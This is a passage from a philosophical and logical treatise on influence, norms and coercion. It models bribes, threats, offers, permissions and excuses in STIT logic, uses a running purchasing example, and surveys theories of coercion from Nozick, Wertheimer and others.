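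The conditions below use markers, because a ranking can always supply them: mark as violations the choices that the ranking rules out.

### Why rational and permitted choices need separate marks

The axioms for v_j have the same form as those for rat_j. Each agent always has a rational choice and a permitted one, and whether its choice is rational or permitted depends on that choice alone. Lorini and Sartor note that their rational choices formally resemble Horty's obligatory ones, but they insist on keeping the two separate so that they can cover incentives to behave badly, such as bribes, as well as incentives to behave well, such as sanctions.

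If every rational choice were permitted (rat_j → ¬v_j), nobody could influence j towards something that j may not do, so the logic could not represent bribery. When i influences j towards p, j next has a rational choice, and by making it j deliberately sees to p. Under this assumption, that choice would also be permitted.

The reverse assumption, ¬v_j → rat_j, is no better. It would make every permitted choice rational, and after i's influence every rational choice sees to p. So XO_j p would hold, meaning that at the next moment j ought to see to p. By promising 4 to j for ordering from B, i would make it j's duty to order from B.

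With separate marks, the sets can coincide, overlap or conflict. As before, ordering from A is worth 5 to j and ordering from B is worth 3. The company's rule permits only A.

| What happens first | Rational for j | Permitted for j | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| i stays quiet | A | A | coincide |
| i promises 2 for B | A or B | A | overlap |
| i promises 4 for B | B | A | conflict |
| i promises 4 for B, after the company announced a fine of 3 for ordering from B | A | A | coincide |

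When the choices that serve j's interest are exactly those the rule allows, nobody can tell from j's orders which of the two j is following. When the two sets only partly overlap, j can still satisfy both, and ◇(rat_j ∧ ¬v_j) is true. When they share no choice, □(rat_j → v_j) is true, and j has to either break the rule or act against its own interest.

An agreement can violate a norm even when it benefits everyone who makes it. In *Forbidding undesirable agreements*, Turrini, Grossi and colleagues (2013) use the plot of *Strangers on a Train*, in which two men consider swapping murders. If both do nothing, each gets a payoff of 2. If each kills the person the other wants dead, each gets 8. Acting alone, each man does best by doing nothing, whatever the other does. But if each can trade his action for the other's, the swap becomes the best deal for both. Turrini and colleagues then label certain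 outcomes as violations, as Anderson and Kanger did, to pick out the agreements that a regulator should forbid. These labels cannot be derived from the payoffs.

### Writing out the conditions

With the markers in place, three formulas express the main ways in which influence can involve a violation:

1. This act of influence breaks a norm: [i infl j]p ∧ v_i
2. Every way of influencing j to p is forbidden: □([i infl j]p → v_i)
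3. Conforming breaks a norm: X□([j dstit]p → v_j)

The first concerns what i actually does, while the second covers everything i could do at that moment. If i secretly pays j but could have won the order by offering simpler paperwork, the first is true and the second is false. The second is trivially true when i has no way of influencing j. Adding ◇[i infl j]p excludes that case.

The first formula is true whenever i influences j and i's choice breaks a norm, even if i doesn't break the norm *by* influencing j. Suppose i phones j with a proper offer while driving, and the law forbids phoning at the wheel. Then [i infl j]p ∧ v_i is true, though nothing is wrong with the influence itself. Using a separate marker for each norm, here one for the traffic law and one for the rules on dealing with buyers, would solve this problem.

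The third formula cannot be trivially true when i influences j. Influence guarantees that j's rational choices at the next moment deliberately see to p, and j always has at least one such choice, so there is always some way for j to conform. But the formula covers only the moment that actually comes next. If the company happens to drop its rule at the same moment as i makes its promise, j may order from B after all. Replacing X with [i stit]X expresses that i's choice guaranteed that conforming would break a norm.

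Whether j may perform an act is a separate matter from how j is likely to perform it. Suppose j may order from B with a director's signature but not without one, and getting the signature is a nuisance. The third formula is false, because j has a permitted way to order from B. Yet after i's promise, j's only rational choice may be to skip the signature. The formula X□(rat_j → v_j) means that at the next moment, every rational choice for j breaks a norm. An auditor predicting violations needs this formula, since the third covers only whether j may do what i wants.

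### The four cells

Suppose [i infl j]p is true. Either i's choice breaks a norm or it doesn't, and either j has a permitted way to conform or has none. This gives the four pairs of answers, now with formulas and an example of each.

| | j may conform: X◇([j dstit]p ∧ ¬v_j) | j may not conform: X□([j dstit]p → v_j) |
|---|---|---|
| **i breaks no norm: ¬v_i** | i cuts B's price below A's and simplifies B's paperwork, so that j prefers B | an auditor, with the company's authority, promises j 4 for ordering from B |
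| **i breaks a norm: v_i** | i buys up A's stock against a competition order, leaving B's as the only quote | a salesman for B secretly promises j 4, though A's quote is better |

The logic allows all four cases. The influence operator contains no violation markers, so changing the markers in a model where i influences j does not affect the influence. For i, this works whenever i has a second choice to leave unmarked. Agent j always has a choice that does not ensure p, so one can mark every way of conforming as a violation and still leave j a permitted choice.

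The two cases on the right involve the same promise and the same response from j, but different norms bind the auditor and the salesman. In the cases on the left, i changes j's duty as well as j's preferences. When B's price falls, the company's rule starts to favor B, and when A has no stock left, B's quote is the best available.

Rong and Ding approximate an agent's power to change duties with ◇[i stit]Xφ, where φ describes the new duties. Both the price cut and the purchase of A's stock fit this formula. But they recall Hohfeld's warning that a legal power differs from the physical power to do something with legal consequences. The formula expresses only what i can bring about, so it cannot show that i had any right to do so.

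### If j may not do it, may i lead j to it?

It seems natural that if j may not do something, i may not get j to do it. Call this the transfer principle:

([i infl j]p ∧ X□([j dstit]p → v_j)) → v_i

The auditor's case shows that it does not follow from the logic. The auditor, i, acts at moment m, and j acts at the next moment.

```
                              +-- h1: j orders from B  (7, rational, v_j)
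         +-- m1: i offers 4 --+
         |                    +-- h2: j orders from A  (5)
moment m +
         |                    +-- h3: j orders from B  (3, v_j)
         +-- m2: no offer ----+
                              +-- h4: j orders from A  (5, rational)
```

The company has authorized the test, so v_i is false everywhere. At m/h1, i influences j to order from B, and ordering from B breaks a norm, but i breaks no norm. The model satisfies all the axioms for choice, rationality and violation, so one would have to add the transfer principle as a further axiom.

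The company's authorization of the test did not release j from its duty, because the company gave permission to the auditor and not to j. If the auditor cancels the order before it reaches B, the company avoids a loss, but j has still done what it was told not to do. In that case p should be "j submits an order to B" rather than "B gets the order".

Whether the test influences j or only observes it depends on j's preferences. If j values keeping the rule at 10, ordering from A is worth 15 to it and ordering from B is worth 7 with the payment. The offer then doesn't change j's rational choice, so [i infl j]b is false. If j cares only about the paperwork and the money, the offer does influence it. The auditor may not know which kind of buyer j is, since the test is meant to find that out. So the auditor needs permission for an act that might turn out to influence j towards a violation.

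Adding the principle as an axiom causes a problem even without authorized tests. Suppose j is so corrupt that it will order from B tomorrow whatever anyone does today. Then, by the plain definition, every other agent influences j to order from B, even one that is asleep. Under the principle, all of them would break a norm whatever they chose. This contradicts the axiom that each agent has some choice that breaks no norm, so the logic would have to rule out buyers like j.

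Replacing influence with strong influence clears the sleeper of a violation, but not a manager who has one inspector and two buyers, each of whom will order from B unless the inspector visits. If the inspector goes to one buyer, the manager strongly influences the other to break the rule, because the other would have ordered from A if the inspector had come. Sending the inspector to neither leads both to break it. Every choice is then a violation, although the manager's only failing is having too few inspectors. One could accept this as a genuine dilemma, but weakening the axiom seems more sensible.

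A weaker version could require that i acts without the consent of whoever j owes the duty to. Directed markers like Lorini's help identify that party. If j's violation would wrong the company, only the company can authorize i to test j, not supplier A. The manager's case needs another exception, perhaps for agents who do what they can to prevent violations. With enough exceptions, though, the principle amounts to a list of norms on influence, each of which must come from outside the logic of influence.

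The converse principle says that if i may not lead j to p, then j may not do p:

([i infl j]p ∧ v_i) → X□([j dstit]p → v_j)

This fails when i buys up A's stock illegally, because j may still order from B. It can fail even when j *must* do what i wants. Suppose B's quote is now the better one, so j must order from B, but j still prefers A for its light paperwork. A salesman for B breaks the rules by promising j 4, and j orders from B. The salesman has broken a norm by leading j to do its duty. If another rule forbids j to take the money, j breaks that rule by taking it, not by placing the order.

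The converse would also let outsiders interfere with what j may do. A rival who wanted to keep B from getting the order could secretly pay j to order from B, and the payment would make the order forbidden. A company might want a rule that disqualifies any supplier that someone has paid the buyer to choose, but that would be a rule about tenders, adopted for separate reasons.

### Permission to ensure and permission to leave possible

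So far, "i may influence j" has been ambiguous. It could mean that i has some permitted way of influencing j, or that every way is permitted. It also leaves unclear how much influence is permitted. Shi separates these points with an example about a river.

A new factory will release a pollutant into a river where an older factory can release up to 60 grams a day. More than 100 grams in total will kill the fish. If the new factory releases 20 grams, it *ensures* that the fish survive. If it releases 60, it only *admits* of their survival, since they will die if the older factory releases more than 40. Suppose the city permits any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". The limit is 40 grams if this permission covers every amount that ensures survival, and 100 if it covers every amount that admits of survival.

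Shi calls both of these strong permissions because they cover every action of a certain kind. A weak permission requires only that some action of that kind be permitted. If a contract requires the new factory to release at least 30 grams, the factory is still permitted to ensure that the fish survive, for example by releasing 35. If the contract requires at least 50, the factory is permitted to leave their survival possible but not to ensure it. Shi proves that none of the four permissions can be defined from the others, though ensuring and admitting are equivalent when there is a single agent and no chance events.

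Applied to influence, ensuring means that i's choice guarantees that j, if rational, will deliberately see to p. This is just [i infl j]p. Admitting means that i's choice leaves it possible that j will rationally see to p:

¬[i stit]X¬(rat_j ∧ [j dstit]p)

The formula needs "and" rather than a conditional. If it used "if rational, j deliberately sees to p" instead, it would be true whenever j could choose irrationally, because a conditional is true when its first part is false. Almost every choice of i's would then count as admitting p.

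The four permissions for i are then:

| | Ensure that j rationally does p | Leave it possible that j rationally does p |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak: some such choice is permitted** | ◇(¬v_i ∧ [i infl j]p) | ◇(¬v_i ∧ ¬[i stit]X¬(rat_j ∧ [j dstit]p)) |
| **Strong: every such choice is permitted** | □([i infl j]p → ¬v_i) | □(¬[i stit]X¬(rat_j ∧ [j dstit]p) → ¬v_i) |

The weak permission to ensure holds exactly when not every way of influencing j to p is forbidden. A salesman normally has this permission, since offering a better price is allowed. The strong permission to ensure would also allow threats and secret payments, so a company that tells its auditor "you may get buyers to break the rule" should say which methods it means.

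A limit on gifts shows why admitting matters. Suppose that i can stay quiet, promise j 2 or promise j 4, and that a rule allows gifts of up to 2. A promise of 4 influences j to order from B, but the rule forbids it. A promise of 2 makes both orders worth 5 to j, so j could rationally choose either. So i has no permitted way to ensure that j rationally orders from B, but it can leave this possible without breaking the rule. The limit fully blocks i only when the buyer prefers A by more than 2. If the buyer prefers A by 1, a permitted gift is enough to influence the order.

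The distinction applies to j as well. Suppose that j, instead of ordering, can pass both quotes to a director, who will pick one. Ordering from B ensures that B gets the order, while passing on the quotes only leaves this possible. A company could forbid j to order from B but permit j to pass on the quotes. If i pays j to pass them on, i influences j to do so, but not towards B's getting the order, because j's action doesn't guarantee that outcome. A norm against influencing buyers towards B would therefore not prohibit this payment.

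### When the influencee has few options left

If i buys up A's stock, whether j still has a duty to see that the order goes to A depends on how one reads "ought implies can". The table applies six of van Berkel and Lyon's ten readings to this duty in two situations. In the first, A's stock is gone, and j can only order from B or send nothing. In the second, j can order from A or pass the quotes to the director.

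| "Ought" implies | Formula | A's stock is gone | The director may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| logical possibility | O_j p → ¬O_j¬p | duty can stand | duty can stand |
| actual possibility | O_j p → ◇p | no duty | duty can stand |
| ability | O_j p → ◇[j stit]p | no duty | duty can stand |
| ability and opportunity | O_j p → (◇[j stit]p ∧ ◇¬p) | no duty | duty can stand |
| control | O_j p → (◇[j stit]p ∧ ◇[j stit]¬p) | no duty | no duty |
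| that one ought to be able | O_j p → O_j◇[j stit]p | duty can stand | duty can stand |

Under the control reading, agent j oddly has no duty in the second situation, even though it could easily do what the company wants. It can make sure that A gets the order, but not that A doesn't, since the director might choose A, so it lacks full control. On this reading, i could release j from its duty by arranging for someone else to be able to put things right. Van Berkel and Lyon remark that this reading is perhaps too strong.

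The ability reading follows from the marker axioms, because j always has a choice that breaks no norm, and if p is obligatory, p holds throughout that choice. So once A runs out of stock, j no longer has a duty to order from A. Whether j may order from B instead depends on the company's exact rule. It may under "take the best quote available", but not under "order from A or come back to us", in which case i has led j towards a violation.

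Keeping the old duty in force requires different models. Dropping the axiom ◇¬v_j and marking all of j's remaining choices as violations would make □(¬v_j → p) true for every p, so j would have every duty at once, including contradictory ones. van Berkel and Lyon avoid this by letting the ideal cases lie outside the present moment. The ideal can then still be that A gets the order, even though nobody can now bring this about. That would suit a company that wants j to keep treating the lost order as something to make up for.

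A prohibition on j behaves differently from a positive duty. When i influences j towards p, p can still fail at the next moment, so j has some choice that does not ensure p. By making that choice, j sees to it that it does not deliberately see to p:

[i infl j]p → X◇[j stit]¬[j dstit]p

This holds however large the promise or threat is. So on the ability reading, influence can never cancel j's duty not to do what i wants. If j orders from B because i has threatened it, j cannot truthfully say it was unable to refuse, so an excuse of duress has to rest on how much worse off refusing would have left j.

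## Coercion and incentives: what separates a threat from an offer

When i threatens j, j can still refuse, so its defence for complying has to be that refusing would have left it worse off. But refusing a large bribe would also leave j worse off than accepting it. If a threat can excuse j and a bribe can't, we need to specify the baseline against which j would have been worse off, and the influence operator doesn't include one.

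### A reward and a penalty with the same effect

Suppose i can either pay j 4 for ordering from B or inflict a loss of 4 on j for ordering from A.

| | Ordering from A | Ordering from B | j's rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 5 | 3 | A |
| Reward of 4 for B | 5 | 7 | B |
| Penalty of 4 for A | 1 | 3 | B |

Sending no order is still worth 0, so it is never j's best option. If i is certain to keep its word, [i infl j]b and [i sinfl j]b are both true, whether i uses the reward or the penalty.

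Each of j's payoffs is 4 lower under the penalty than under the reward. A rational choice depends only on how j's options compare, so j makes the same choice in both cases. But j ends up with 7 under the reward and 3 under the penalty, when it would have had 5 if i had left it alone.

Lorini and Sartor cite Leibniz, who counted precepts backed by punishment and reward alike among the causes of voluntary action. Writing out the proposal in full doesn't separate the two either. Let s be something that i may do after j has placed its order. Lorini and Sartor give no formula for a conditional proposal, but their operators are enough to write one:

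[i stit]X((a → X[i rstit]s) ∧ (b → X[i rstit]¬s))

This means that i's present choice guarantees that i, if rational, will do s after j orders from A and refrain from s after j orders from B. When s is "i damages j's van", the formula describes a threat. When s is "i keeps its money", it describes an offer, because i then pays only after an order from B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion makes the same point about ordinary proposals. "Your money or your life" is robbery from a man in an alley, but it could also be a drug company's offer of a cure.

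So the model needs a baseline. Hillel Steiner proposed a simple test in 1975, which Stevens discusses in *Coercive Offers*. It compares how good it is for the recipient to comply, to refuse, and to have received no proposal at all:

| | Comply | Refuse | No proposal | Steiner's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 7 | 5 | 5 | comply > refuse = no proposal |
| Threat | 3 | 1 | 5 | no proposal > comply > refuse |
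| Both at once, a "throffer" | 7 | 1 | 5 | comply > no proposal > refuse |

Stevens objects that a proposal can be an offer even when refusing is better than complying. If i promises j only 1 for ordering from B, complying is worth 4 and refusing is worth 5. This proposal fails Steiner's condition, but it is clearly an offer, though a poor one. A simpler test avoids the problem by counting a proposal as a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient below the baseline, and as an offer otherwise. The Stanford entry uses roughly this test, so it counts throffers as threats.

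For Steiner the baseline is whatever would have happened without the proposal. That choice is where most of the disagreement lies.

### Nozick and the expected course of events

Modern discussion of the subject starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry, P coerces Q into not doing something when all of the following hold:

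- P wants to keep Q from doing it.
- P communicates a claim to Q.
- According to the claim, P will respond to the act with a consequence that makes it less desirable to Q than not acting.
- Q finds the claim credible.
- Q does not do it.
- Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Coercion is a much narrower notion than influence, which requires neither intention nor communication nor success. The logic also does not represent j's reasons. Kiener's entry *Coercion* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber. On the usual view, the robber has not coerced this victim. A full definition of coercion in STIT logic would therefore need operators for intention and belief as well as a baseline.

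Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". He also raised the best-known problem with this definition. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he tells the slave that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. Compared with the expected course of events, this proposal can only improve the slave's situation, so it is an offer. But the slave acts to escape a beating, and the owner seems to have threatened him.

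The purchasing case can take the same form. Suppose that i has damaged j's van every month for years, whatever j orders, and that this lowers j's payoff by 4 each time. This month i promises to leave the van alone if j orders from B. Ordering from A is now worth 1 to j and ordering from B is worth 3, the same payoffs as under the penalty. But without the promise j could have expected at most 1, so relative to the expected course of events i has made an offer.

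"Expected" can refer to what we predict or to what we may demand of people, and in the slave case these differ. When they differ, Nozick compares the proposal with whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer a world without beatings, and compared with that world the owner's proposal is a threat.

Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preferences matter when Nozick's two baselines diverge, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines agree. He concluded that they should always matter. But, as the Stanford entry replies, most people would like to be paid for doing nothing. If their preferences set the baseline, an employer who warns that shirkers will lose their jobs is making a coercive threat, and so is an electricity company that warns it will cut off customers who don't pay. Gorr's objection seems sound to me as a matter of consistency,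 but his alternative counts far too many proposals as coercive.

Harry Frankfurt raised a different problem, which the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) summarizes. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they expected to be, but he is only making a poorer offer, not a threat. Frankfurt suggested a "subtraction baseline", which is how the recipient would fare without whatever the proposer would contribute. Without the merchant, the customer would have his money and no goods, just as he would if he refused the higher price. Without the slave owner's contribution, there would be no beating, so the owner's proposal counts as a threat, and this conclusion doesn't require a moral premise.

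### Wertheimer and the moralized baseline

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) builds morality into the baseline directly. Its account has three premises:

- Only threats coerce.
- A proposal is a threat if the proposer indicates that, on refusal, it will make the recipient worse off than the recipient *ought* to be. Usually this means violating the recipient's rights.
- A threat coerces only if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

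Garnett's "Coercion" (*Ethics*, 2018) presents the main argument for this approach with two cases adapted from Wertheimer. In the first, a private pharmacist sells a customer urgently needed medicine for a fair price of $50. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine for free, demands a $50 kickback for it. Both pharmacists refuse to hand over the medicine without $50. But only the second customer could demand the money back on the ground of coercion, and the obvious explanation is that only this customer had a right to the medicine.

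The subtraction baseline cannot explain the difference between the two pharmacists. If we leave out what either pharmacist would contribute, the customer has no medicine, so both proposals count as offers. Frankfurt's test works when the proposer would otherwise do harm, but it fails when the proposer owes the recipient help.

The next table applies the three baselines to five proposals. Each number is what j would get by ordering from A if things went as that baseline requires. Refusing the reward leaves j with 5. Refusing any of the other proposals leaves it with 1, and complying gives it 3.

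| What i proposes to do | Expected course of events | What j is entitled to | Without i's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay j 4 for ordering from B | 5: offer | 5: offer | 5: offer |
| damage j's van for the first time if j orders from A | 5: threat | 5: threat | 5: threat |
| stop its monthly damage to the van if j orders from B | 1: offer | 5: threat | 5: threat |
| stop giving j free lifts to work if j orders from A | 5: threat | 1: offer | 1: offer |
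| as payroll clerk, withhold a refund owed to j if j orders from A | 5: threat | 5: threat | 1: offer |

Four of these proposals give j identical payoffs, so j's current options and preferences are not enough to distinguish them. The model also needs facts about i's past conduct or j's rights. The baseline cannot always be one of i's available choices. The slave's situation, for example, might need to be compared with never having been enslaved, which the owner cannot bring about by any choice that morning. It is safer to specify the baseline as a separate value for each agent at each moment.

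A baseline must also specify a time. Suppose i speaks for B and buys up A's stock on Monday. On Tuesday i withdraws B's old quote and offers j new terms worth only 1, which j accepts because it would otherwise get 0. David Zimmerman's account would treat Tuesday's offer as coercive, because it compares j's position with the one j would have been in if i had not interfered. In the kind of example he uses, an employer prevents anyone from building boats, then offers someone stranded on an island a job at very low pay. The Stanford entry replies that the coercion, if there is any, lies in preventing the boats rather than in the job offer. A STIT model gives this reply some support. The purchase and the offer happen at different moments, each with its own violation marker, so a norm can forbid Monday's purchase without forbidding Tuesday's offer.

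Moralized accounts also face awkward cases, and Garnett lists three. A government deters drunk drivers with a fair penalty. Someone tells a partner who is desperately in love with them that they will leave unless the partner cuts ties with his or her religious community. Someone offers a person in extreme poverty $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price. The proposer doesn't threaten to violate a right that holds all things considered in any of these cases, so Wertheimer's account implies that nobody is coerced, but many people have the intuition that these are cases of coercion.

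Garnett's own solution is to accept two concepts of coercion. In the first, coercion is a kind of wrong, and he thinks the moralized account of it is broadly correct. In the second, coercion is a way in which someone's life can go badly, namely by being subject to another person's will. The drunk driver may be coerced in this second sense even though the government wrongs nobody. A marker such as v_i can record only the wrong. Recording the harm to j's independence would require a separate measure of how well things go for j, and j's payoffs might not be a good one, since j could receive high payoffs in return for its subjection.

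### When "coercion" already contains "wrong"

A moralized definition of coercion seems circular if the logic is supposed to derive whether i has done wrong. Suppose we define "i coerces j towards p" as [i infl j]p ∧ v_i, together with some condition about threats. Then it is a theorem that coercion breaks a norm. But we must establish v_i before we can establish that i coerced j, so we can never learn anything new about i from the theorem.

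In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman starts from the thought that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. But if coercion is an essentially moral concept, people who disagree about whether capitalism is coercive must first settle what is right and wrong about capitalism, and calling it "coercive" adds nothing to the argument. Stephen White, in *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015), finds a similar circle in the claim that coercion is wrong because its victim does not choose freely. If our main reason for calling the choice unfree is that the victim was coerced, we have not explained the objection to coercion.

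Wertheimer's definition is less circular than the crude one, because it contains the wrongness of the *threatened act* and not of the threat. These belong to different moments. The argument for v_i then runs as follows:

1. At m, i commits itself to doing s if j orders from A.
2. Doing s would break a norm at the later moment when i does it.
3. If doing something would break a norm, threatening to do it in order to get one's way also breaks a norm.
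4. So i breaks a norm at m.

We can learn something new from this argument, since someone could know that damaging vans is wrong without having considered threats to damage them. The argument depends on the principle that a threat inherits the wrongness of the threatened act, which Niko Kolodny calls the "inheritance" view and Mitchell Berman defends. Benjamin Sachs offers some support for this view by arguing that making a threat makes the threatener more likely to carry it out.

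The inheritance principle has counterexamples in both directions. Some people think that a state may threaten nuclear retaliation even though it would be wrong to retaliate. And blackmail is wrong even though blackmailers often threaten to do things that they have every right to do. The principle also doesn't explain why a conditional threat might be worse than announcing the same harm unconditionally. So the logic has to include it as an extra axiom with exceptions.

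The alternative is to define coercion without moral terms and judge it afterwards. *Are Markets Coercive?* recommends this for property rights, which restrict people's options under the threat of state power. It argues that markets do coerce, and that the useful question is how much this should worry us. The answer might be a lot in a company town and very little in a competitive market with a decent safety net. The system of markers fits this approach well because it describes the influence first and adds v_i separately. But a marker is either true or false, so it can't represent degrees of concern.

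For a formal model, I think the choice between these approaches matters less than it does in philosophy, provided that the norms on ordinary harm come first. A modeler has to specify j's entitlements somewhere. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) represents a person's basic entitlements explicitly in a mathematical model of how AI systems can assist people, and uses the model to distinguish coercion from deception, exploitation and other failures. The payoffs of 5 and 3 put j's whole well-being on a single scale, which the paper avoids because it would imply that any part of a person's life is available for trade.

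### What it costs to threaten and to offer

So far i has lost nothing by keeping its word. In practice, i must provide the reward if its offer succeeds, but need not carry out its threat if the threat succeeds. Suppose the order is worth 6 to i, and that i would lose 4 by providing the reward and 5, in effort and legal risk, by damaging the van.

| i's result | j orders from B | j orders from A |
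|---|---|---|
| Reward | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0 |
| Threat | 6 | −5 |

If j complies with probability q, i's expected payoff is 2q from the reward and 6q − 5(1 − q), or 11q − 5, from the threat. The threat is better for i whenever q is above 5/9. At q = 0.9, i expects 4.9 from the threat and 1.8 from the reward. When compliance is reliable, i rarely has to carry out the threat but usually has to give the reward.

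Threats can also be larger than rewards. Agent i will never pay more than 6 for an order worth 6, but it could threaten j with a loss of 400 instead of 4 at no extra cost, as long as j is certain to give in. Agent i can also threaten ten buyers at once with van damage. If each buyer expects the others to comply, each expects to be the only one punished for refusing, so all ten give in and i spends nothing, whereas ten rewards would have cost it 40.

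Neither proposal is credible on its own. Once j has ordered from B, i would rather keep the 4, and once j has ordered from A, damaging the van costs i 5 and gains it nothing. Unless i has another reason to keep its word, its rational choice is to break it, so the formula above for a conditional proposal is false. An honest supplier can solve this with a contract, since a court will enforce a lawful promise of payment. To make the threat credible, i has to rely on its reputation or on visible anger, because no court will enforce a promise to damage a van.

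*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) studies payments as a commitment device in games. One player offers to pay another for sticking to an assigned strategy. The payer will pay up to the most it could lose if the other player deviated, and the receiver accepts if the payment covers what it would gain by deviating. The payer's limit is based on the worst case because it may not know the other player's payoffs and so can't predict which deviation would be tempting. In the purchasing case, i would pay up to 6, j needs at least 2 to compensate for giving up A, and any payment in between could support an order from B.

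Neither of these limits depends on whether the receiver was entitled to deviate. A neighbor might profit by building a noisy workshop on their own land or by stealing my tools. Paying them not to build is an ordinary trade, but the same payment not to steal is protection money. The equilibrium can be identical in both cases, so only a baseline of rights distinguishes them.

Barron and Guo (2019) show how agents can use threats to exploit an arrangement meant to support cooperation. In their model, a principal deals with a series of agents, each for a short time. The agents tell one another when the principal cheats, and the prospect of punishment by later agents helps keep the principal honest. But an agent who has shirked can demand pay by threatening to report falsely that the principal cheated. Such threats can destroy cooperation altogether. Some cooperation returns if everyone can observe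 the agents' effort or the payments, or if the principal has a separate ongoing relationship with each agent.

The asymmetry also affects how one should write norms. When i's threat succeeds, nobody damages a van on the actual history, so nobody breaks a norm against damaging vans, and an auditor who looks only for damage will find nothing. By contrast, a successful reward results in a payment. A norm that covers successful threats has to mark i's choice at m, when i makes the threat.

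### Lawful and unlawful proposals

In the following cases, the company's rule again requires j to take A's quote, which is the better one.

| Proposal | May the influencer make it? | May j conform? |
|---|---|---|
| The company promises j a bonus for ordering from A | yes | yes |
| The company announces a fine for ordering from B | yes | yes |
| A steel supplier will raise its price, as its contract with the company allows, if A gets the order | yes, unless some other law forbids it | no |
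| A friend of A's will damage j's van if j orders from B | no | yes |
| A friend of B's will damage j's van if j orders from A | no | no, though j may have an excuse |

Theories of coercion differ on whether the company's fine is coercive. On a moralized view it is not, since nobody has a right to break the rule without penalty. Non-moralized views can count it as justified coercion. Kiener describes the same disagreement over a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". On either view, v_i is false for the company, so the disagreement would matter only if a norm used the word "coerce" without defining it.

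A lawful sanction can be used unlawfully. An employer may fire people, but it may not threaten to fire someone unless they agree to sex. A person may report a crime, but demanding payment for staying silent about it is blackmail. So v_i has to attach to the whole proposal, including what i demands, not just to the act i threatens.

### Ordering under duress

The hardest case for j is one where giving in seems right. Suppose that, counting everyone's interests, the outcome is worth 10 if A gets the order and 6 if B gets it. Agent i threatens to inflict a harm of 20 on a third party, k, if j orders from A.

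| Value of the outcome | Order goes to A | Order goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 10 | 6 |
| Threat that i is certain to carry out | 10 − 20 = −10 | 6 |

j's private payoffs differ from these. If j doesn't care about k, ordering from A is still worth 5 to j and ordering from B is worth 3, so the threat doesn't influence j. If j counts a fifth of k's loss as its own, the value of ordering from A falls to 1, and j's rational choice is B.

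As with the rise in the price of steel, an outcome-based norm now requires j to order from B, whether or not the threat influences j. By threatening k, who is innocent, i has made it j's duty to do what i wants. A buyer who cares about k fulfills this duty, which a callous buyer violates by sticking to the company's rule.

Under a fixed rule to take the better quote, ordering from B still makes v_j true, no matter how many people i threatens. The company could add an exception for threats of serious harm, which would make v_j false in those cases. Without such an exception, j has broken the rule, and the remaining question is whether to hold the violation against j.

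The outcome-based result holds only if i is certain to carry out its threat. If i can still back down after j has ordered from A, that order leads to 10 on some histories and −10 on others. Neither of j's choices then dominates the other, so on Horty's account j has no duty either way. If the norm uses expected value instead, and i will carry out the threat with probability q, ordering from A is worth 10 − 20q. This is less than 6 when q is above 1/5, so j's duty depends on its estimate of how likely i is to do something wrong.

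According to the Stanford entry, White thinks the distinctive wrong of many threats is that by making the harm conditional on j's choice, i makes j responsible for preventing something that i could prevent by not doing it. White thinks this burden can be unfair even when the threatened act is not wrong in itself, as when someone threatens to harm themselves unless another person stays with them.

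### Permission and excuse

A permission, or justification, means that j did nothing wrong in the circumstances. An excuse means that j did something wrong but that we should not fully blame it. With a further marker e_j for "j has an excuse", the difference is easy to write:

- j was permitted to order from B: [j dstit]b ∧ ¬v_j
- j was not permitted but has an excuse: [j dstit]b ∧ v_j ∧ e_j

If j only has an excuse, the company has still suffered a breach of duty and may want to cancel the order or ask for compensation, even if it doesn't discipline j. If the rule permitted the order, the company has no complaint against j. Neither result clears i, and choosing a victim with a good excuse does not improve i's position.

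On the traditional account, someone has an excuse for an act if it was unintentional or if they lacked the control or willpower to prevent it. Frankfurt set a similar condition for coercion itself, which he said occurs only if the threat arouses a desire so strong that the victim would give in whether or not they thought it reasonable. But the influence operator describes an agent that could refuse and has a rational reason not to. The Stanford entry notes that many people respond to threats in this calm and deliberate way, and concludes that most pleas of coercion will need a justification instead of an excuse.

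If an excuse could cover pressure that is hard but not impossible to resist, the test for it would need a baseline as well as a measure of the pressure. Joel Feinberg's account points toward this broader notion of excuse, since it measures coercion by how unwelcome the alternatives seem to the person choosing. But the size of the pressure again fails to distinguish the reward from the penalty. Complying leaves j better off than refusing by 2 in both cases, and the two differences stay equal when the stakes are multiplied by a hundred. If size were enough, a buyer who could not resist an enormous bribe would have as good an excuse as one whose family was in danger, which most people reject.

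Another proposal is that giving in to a threat is justified whenever it does less harm than refusing. This fits the case of k, and it allows someone to injure another person to avoid being killed, but not to kill to avoid being injured. But it is too permissive as a general principle. We don't permit taking one person's spare kidney without consent, even though that would do less harm than letting another person die.

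Wertheimer's requirement that the victim have no reasonable alternative is a moral test. Kiener uses two threats to illustrate the idea that a victim must be entitled to give in. A victim may be entitled to damage a car to avoid losing an arm, but not to kill someone to save the victim's own flowers. So the same threat can count as coercion for one purpose and not for another. A threat to break j's windows wrongs j, but it won't excuse j for killing someone, and it may not invalidate j's signature on a contract if j could have refused and claimed compensation for the windows. Berman therefore doubts that there is a single concept of coercion. A logic can accommodate this by representing v_i, e_j and the validity of j's agreement separately, instead of deriving all three from one predicate.

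### Agents who give way

If companies always forgive buyers who give in to threats, threats become more worthwhile. The Stanford entry points out that coercion differs from natural emergencies in this respect, because excusing sailors who throw cargo overboard does not make storms more likely.

The payoffs from the duress case show when a policy of refusing is better for j. Suppose that i always threatens a buyer it expects to give in. If i expects j to refuse, it still makes the threat with probability t, out of spite or because it has misjudged j, and then carries it out. A policy of giving in always yields j 6. A policy of refusing yields 10 when there is no threat and −10 when there is one, which averages 10 − 20t. Refusing is better as long as t is below 1/5.

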